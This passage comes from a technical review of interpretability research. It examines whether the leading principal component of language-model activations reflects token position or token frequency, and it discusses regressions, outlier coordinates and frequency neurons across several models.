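| Position part of tokens 4 to 256 | 10.23 | 6.11 |
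| Content of the first four tokens | 8.20 | 6.63 |
| Content of tokens 4 to 256 | 10.55 | 6.85 |

The damage from the first four tokens is hard to interpret because their position part helps create attention sinks. Dong and colleagues found that removing it from queries and keys largely eliminated the sinks. The figures for tokens 4 to 256 are more informative. The model without position encoding relied on their position part about as much as on their content. The rotary model hardly relied on it, presumably because its attention heads get distances from the rotation.

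Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared what each attention head does in a particular text with its average behaviour for the same kinds of token. Some of the heads that departed most from their average tracked position. This ranking can help locate heads that use position, but it does not measure how much the model's predictions depend on them.

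### Predicting position from PC1

If position produced the dominant PC1 of the residual stream, a token's PC1 score should predict its position in the passage. Delisle and Tan tested this with linear regressions that predict the logarithm of position. For five of their eight models, the table gives R², the share of variance in log position that each regression explained on new text.

| Model | PC1 alone | Random direction | Random direction at right angles to PC1 | Full vector without PC1 | Full vector |
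|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

Across all eight models, PC1 alone explained 17 to 26 per cent of the variance in log position, while the full vector explained 92 to 99 per cent. PC1 did about as well as the 95th percentile of 32 random directions.

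That comparison makes PC1 look less informative than it is. A random direction almost always overlaps at least slightly with PC1, and PC1's variance is so large that even a slight overlap accounts for most of the direction's variance (97 per cent on average in GPT-2). Random directions orthogonal to PC1 explained only 2 to 8 per cent of the variance in log position.

Still, PC1 may indicate little more than whether a token comes first. The passages in a related sample from Delisle and Tan averaged 76 tokens. In passages of exactly that length, a variable equal to 1 on the first token and 0 on all others would have an R² of 0.18 with the logarithm of position, because the logarithm is far below its average at the first token. Most of the models have measured values close to this, so their PC1 scores may not distinguish the tenth token from the fiftieth.

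The high values for the full vector show that position is easy to recover from the residual stream, including in models with rotary encoding. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, removing PC1 barely changes the regression. Discarding PC1 to remove massive activations therefore leaves most of the positional information in the data, so a researcher still has to subtract the position means.

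## Token frequency

Common and rare tokens can produce different activations regardless of topic, so a leading component may reflect how common a token is. Subtracting the mean activation at each position does not remove this effect, because common words occur at almost every position.

Token counts roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the share of the k-th most common vocabulary entry is proportional to k^(−α), with α close to 1. With α = 1 and 128,256 entries, the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, the shares would be:

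| Most common entries | Share of the vocabulary | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.008% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 61% |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the entries would therefore fill most rows of the activation matrix. Let p_k be the share of entry k, m_k its mean activation vector, S_k the covariance matrix over its occurrences and μ the overall mean. Then

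C = Σ p_k (m_k − μ)(m_k − μ)ᵀ + Σ p_k S_k

The first sum comes from differences between words, and the second from differences between the contexts in which the same word occurs. Both sums give common words the most weight.

Computing token frequency is also useful for prediction. With no context, a model's best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its share of the text. Favouring common tokens therefore helps when the model's prediction is uncertain, and neurons that contribute to this could be active together.

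In PCA, the weight of common words has a different effect from the computation of frequency. A few common words can account for most of a component's variance even if the component's scores do not rank words by frequency.

### From word counts to eigenvalues

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, derive a spectrum directly from word counts. They study training with 4-bit numbers, but the derivation applies to token embeddings in general. It makes three assumptions:

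- The shares p_k follow a power law with α above 1.
- Every token's embedding v_k has length 1.
- The dot product of any two embeddings is at most of order 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates, so the embeddings are nearly at right angles.

The matrix they analyse is A = Σ p_k v_k v_kᵀ, which is the covariance matrix of the embeddings over a text, but without centring. The proof has four steps:

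1. Put the embeddings in the columns of a matrix B and the shares on the diagonal of a matrix P, so that A = BPBᵀ. This has the same nonzero eigenvalues as P^½BᵀBP^½.
2. BᵀB has ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere, so P^½BᵀBP^½ equals P plus a small matrix Δ.
3. Adding Δ moves each eigenvalue by no more than Δ's largest singular value, which is at most of order 1/√d.
4. As d grows, the k-th eigenvalue of A therefore approaches p_k, for any fixed k.

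For a model of realistic size, the proof covers only the first few eigenvalues. With 4,096 coordinates, 1/√d is 0.016, and only five entries in the Zipf example have a larger share than that. The eigenvalues also can't all equal the shares, because the eigenvalues must add up to 1 and the 4,096 most common entries make up only 72 per cent of the text. Huang and colleagues nevertheless use the power law for all d eigenvalues in the rest of their analysis.

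The assumption of equal lengths is also doubtful. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work in which training tended to push rare words further from the origin. If lengths vary, the k-th eigenvalue depends on p_k times the squared length, so longer vectors for rare words would flatten the spectrum.

Huang and colleagues tested their theory on the feed-forward blocks of a model the size of GPT-2 Small. One of their measurements implies that the leading direction accounted for about 40 per cent of the total squared size of the activations. No token makes up 40 per cent of English text, so these activations must share a direction for some reason other than the frequency of a single token. Jha and Reagen reported exponents of 1.1 to 1.3 for feed-forward neurons, which are close to the exponent in Zipf's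 law, but many processes produce power laws, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a common cause.

Even if the assumptions held exactly, PC1 would not measure frequency. Word counts can determine the spectrum without producing a component that ranks words by frequency. Without centring, the k-th component would be close to the embedding of the k-th most common token, so the first would have a large score on "the" and scores near zero on everything else. With centring, if three tokens have perpendicular embeddings and make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the text, PC1's loadings on the embeddings are 0.78, −0.60 and −0.19. The rarest token then falls between the other two.

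### Word vectors and embedding matrices

The first evidence that leading components follow frequency came from static word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu, Bhat and Viswanath, 2018) found that the top components of these vectors were related to word frequency. Subtracting the mean vector and removing the top components, about one for every hundred dimensions, improved results on word similarity tests.

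Mu and colleagues gave every word one row in the PCA, so common words had no extra weight, and the relation to frequency must come from the vectors themselves.

Removing dominant directions does not always help. According to Hämmerl and colleagues, Rajaee and Pilehvar found that doing so improved sentence comparisons with an ordinary pretrained model but worsened them after the model was finetuned for that task. Hämmerl and colleagues found the same in their own multilingual experiments.

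The embedding and unembedding matrices of language models also contain information about frequency. A post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs appear to universally learn a feature in their embeddings*, reports a direction related to log frequency in 20 models with between 10 million and 70 billion parameters. The method was:

1. Compute the principal components of the embedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary entry.
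2. Regress the logarithm of each token's count on the scores of one component at a time.
3. Keep every component with a p-value of 0.05 or less, and combine them into one direction.

The projection onto this direction typically correlated with log frequency at about 0.9. But the direction may combine hundreds of components. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a component that explained only 0.008 per cent of the variance in log frequency would pass the test. Even if no component were related to frequency, about 38 of GPT-2 Small's 768 would pass by chance. The result shows that a linear regression can recover frequency from the embeddings, but not that any leading component represents it.

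For most of the models, the token counts came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, instead of the model's own training data. As a check, the post's author trained two small models on Shakespeare's works, with single characters as tokens, and one of them gave the highest correlation of all. However, this text has fewer than a hundred distinct tokens, and a regression with many candidate components can easily fit so few points.

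One reader of the post suggested that the direction might reflect how little training had changed the vectors of rare tokens. The author agreed that the model would learn nothing about a token missing from the training data, but pointed to two very rare characters that did not fit the pattern.

Steering GPT-2 Small along the direction made its output tokens rarer or more common, as expected, but only at extreme strengths. After a prompt that the model normally continued with "Paris", steering could produce the rarer "Cologne" or the more common "London". Forcing the model to always output its most or least frequent token took a vector more than 1,000 units long, whereas about 100 units was enough for other features. A direction from which frequency is easy to recover may therefore have little influence on the output.

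### Outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

Some evidence for the role of token frequency inside the model comes from single coordinates of the residual stream. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied coordinates whose normalisation parameters are unusually large across layers. BERT and RoBERTa each have two such coordinates.

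Setting the 48 parameters for two specific coordinates in BERT to zero cut the model's accuracy on a sentence-reasoning test from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. Removing two random coordinates had no effect.

Puccetti and colleagues then measured the correlation between the size of each coordinate's activations and the frequency of the token being read. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates, but it varied by layer. For coordinate 381, it was highest in BERT's middle layers, where disabling the coordinate also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, it was high in the early layers and fell in later ones, while disabling the coordinate did more damage to word prediction. The pattern was similar when special tokens were excluded.

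The correlation does not establish that frequency causes the outliers. In BERT's tenth layer, disabling the two coordinates also removed the strong attention to special tokens and punctuation. The coordinates might serve to direct attention, and correlate with frequency only because these tokens are very common.

Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers in an image model, which has no vocabulary of words. They found none in a protein model or an audio model, and suggested that these models' small vocabularies might be the reason. Hämmerl and colleagues mention a competing explanation by Luo and colleagues, who found that a version of RoBERTa trained without positional embeddings had no outliers, though it also predicted text much worse.

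### The last layer

The last layer determines the next token, so the relevant frequency there is that of the predicted token rather than the input token. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates with extreme values on most inputs, unlike massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens. They selected each coordinate whose median activation was in the top 1 per cent of all activations in the layer, ranked by size.

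They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words and tested whether each model predicted the first token of the next word. They then set either the outlier coordinates or all the other coordinates to zero:

| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with only outliers | Different tokens predicted, unchanged | Different tokens predicted without outliers |
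|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
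| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outliers reduced accuracy and made the predictions more varied. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only its outliers kept, OLMo predicted "the" 21,532 times out of 50,000, yet its accuracy was still 7.4 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent when the same number of random coordinates were kept. Macocco and colleagues suggest that OLMo reached this accuracy by favouring common words, since "the" and "a" together were the correct answer in 7.5 per cent of cases.

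OPT, Gemma and StableLM do not fit the pattern. OPT and Gemma hardly depended on their outliers, which contributed almost nothing to the logits of the tokens they appeared to promote. StableLM did depend on its outliers, but its predictions became much less varied without them.

#### A constant preference for common tokens

Macocco and colleagues then calculated how much the outliers contribute to each token's logit. When Pythia-12B predicted a common word such as "the", its 36 outlier coordinates contributed about as much as the other 5,084 together. When it predicted "States", the outliers still raised the logit of "the" by about 5, but the other coordinates raised the logit of "States" by more. The outliers therefore act almost like a constant bias towards common words, which the other coordinates override when another word fits the context better.

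Centring the activations before PCA removes the constant part of this preference, so only its variation between tokens can influence the components. Macocco and colleagues did not run PCA on the activations, so we do not know how much of the preference would remain after centring.

A model can favour common words by means other than the outliers. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had just one outlier coordinate, yet it already predicted too many common words and used only 667 different tokens. More outliers appeared by about step 3,000, and by step 16,000 removing them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

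#### The conflict with BERT

Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite effect in BERT, where removing the outliers made the model predict common words more often and rare words less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the models and from how each team defined an outlier. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas their eight models predict the next token from earlier text.

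The two teams also intervened in different layers. Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers in every layer, which disrupted attention. A model that has lost information about the context may predict common words instead. Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer, after the attention computations were complete. Disabling the outliers in BERT's last layer alone would help to distinguish between these explanations.

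#### Token-frequency neurons

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found feed-forward neurons in the last layer that raise or lower each token's logit roughly in proportion to its log frequency. If p_k is the frequency of token k, adding c log p_k to its logit multiplies its probability by p_k^c before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With c = 0.1, the probability of a token relative to one a thousand times rarer roughly doubles.

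These neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall distribution of tokens, which changes the model's confidence. If several of them respond to the same uncertainty, they form a real co-activating group, but one that adjusts predictions instead of representing anything in the text. Macocco and colleagues leave open whether the neurons and the outlier coordinates belong to the same mechanism. A link is plausible because the last feed-forward block writes strongly to many of the outlier coordinates.

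### Frequency in the middle layers

Delisle and Tan repeated their regressions in the middle layers, replacing the current token's position with its log frequency. The table gives R² for the same five models, and the figures for random directions are again 95th percentiles.

| Model | PC1 alone | Random direction at right angles to PC1 | Full vector without PC1 | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
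| GPT-2 | 0.000 | 0.062 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.002 | 0.088 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.919 | 0.933 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.048 | 0.916 | 0.915 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.938 | 0.942 |

In all eight models, the full vector explained 92 to 95 per cent of the variance in log frequency, but PC1 alone explained at most 1.4 per cent. Frequency therefore does not account for PC1's large size.

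The high values for the full vector are weak evidence that the model computes frequency. If the residual stream still identifies the current token, a regression can learn the frequency of each common token separately, even if the model never computes it. A useful control would be to shuffle the frequencies among the vocabulary entries and repeat the regression. If the shuffled values were almost as easy to predict, the original result would reflect the token's identity rather than its frequency.

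PC1 also captures little of the model's uncertainty about the next token. It explained 2 to 6 per cent of the variance in prediction entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, while the full vector explained 62 to 76 per cent.

#### A rank correlation that seems to disagree

For Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan also report a clear relation between PC1 and frequency. Across all tokens, the rank correlation between absolute PC1 score and token frequency had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.55, although the regression on PC1 had an R² of only 0.002.

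The two results are compatible because R² depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas a rank correlation uses only their order. Suppose that one token in a hundred has a massive activation and a PC1 score of 990, whatever its frequency. The other tokens have scores around −10, which fall by exactly 1 for each standard deviation of log frequency. The rank correlation across all tokens then has a magnitude of 0.98, but the R² is 0.0001 because the tokens with massive activations account for nearly all of the variance.

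The correlation also reverses for first tokens, to −0.62, so more common words tended to have lower scores there but higher scores at later positions. PC1 therefore doesn't even rank tokens consistently by frequency across positions.

PC1 may still follow frequency among ordinary tokens, but that variation is too small to explain its dominance. These measurements do not show whether PC1 would be more or less closely related to frequency if a researcher removed the tokens with massive activations and refitted.

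### Where frequency can produce a leading component

The evidence differs by layer, and so does the frequency that each study measured:

| Activations or weights | Frequency of | Relation to the leading components |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors | The word itself | Present in the top few components |
| Embedding matrices of language models | The token itself | Recoverable by combining many components |
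| Middle layers of the residual stream | The token the model reads | Almost absent from PC1, recoverable from the full vector |
| Last layer of the residual stream | The token the model predicts | Strong effect of outlier coordinates in five of eight models, PCA untested |

None of these studies applied PCA to the activations of feed-forward neurons. A frequency component is most likely to appear in the last feed-forward block, where Stolfo and colleagues found their token frequency neurons. A researcher could check for one by correlating each component's scores with the log frequency of the current token and, separately, with that of the predicted token.

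The share of a component's variance that comes from differences between words is also worth measuring. For a component v, this share is vᵀC_word v / vᵀCv, where C_word is the first sum in the formula for C at the start of this section. A high share with a low correlation to log frequency would mean that the component separates particular words without ranking them by frequency. Tokens that occur only once inflate the share, because their mean equals their single activation vector, so the calculation should leave out very rare tokens.

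### Counting each word once

Giving every vocabulary entry the same total weight, for example by dividing the weight of each occurrence by the entry's number of occurrences, reduces the influence of common words. This can reverse the order of the components. Suppose that three neurons activate at 1 on "the", which makes up 8 per cent of the text, and three others activate at 1 on any of 5,000 surnames, which together make up 1 per cent. All six are at 0 elsewhere, and the vocabulary again has 128,256 entries.

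| Weighting | Variance of the "the" component | Variance of the surname component |
|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Every vocabulary entry counts equally | 0.00002 | 0.11 |

Both analyses are correct. Counting tokens shows which neurons vary together as the model processes ordinary text, while counting vocabulary entries shows which neurons distinguish the words in its vocabulary, including those that rarely occur. Weighting entries equally would suit a search for groups of neurons that respond to names or technical terms, but it would be misleading in an account of what a layer does most of the time.

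Equal weights also make the result noisier, because the mean for a token with three occurrences is unreliable yet counts as much as the mean for "the". Setting a minimum number of occurrences helps, as does a compromise such as using at most a hundred occurrences of each token.

Equal weighting is not clearly better in practice either. Mu and colleagues counted every word once, but Huang and colleagues point to a later method, Zipfian whitening, which weights words by frequency. Yokoi and colleagues, who invented the method, reported that using these weights when whitening word vectors improved results on language tasks.

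Neither weighting removes frequency as a variable. If a neuron's activation rises steadily with log frequency, it will still do so when every word counts once, and the wider range of rare words may increase its variance. A researcher can remove frequency by regressing each neuron's activation on log frequency and analysing the residuals. Subtracting each neuron's mean activation for each token also removes every other fixed difference between words, so only the second sum in the formula for C remains. The components then show which neurons vary together when the same word appears in different contexts, but they would miss a group of neurons that always responds to the same word, such as the near-duplicates that Gurnee and colleagues found.
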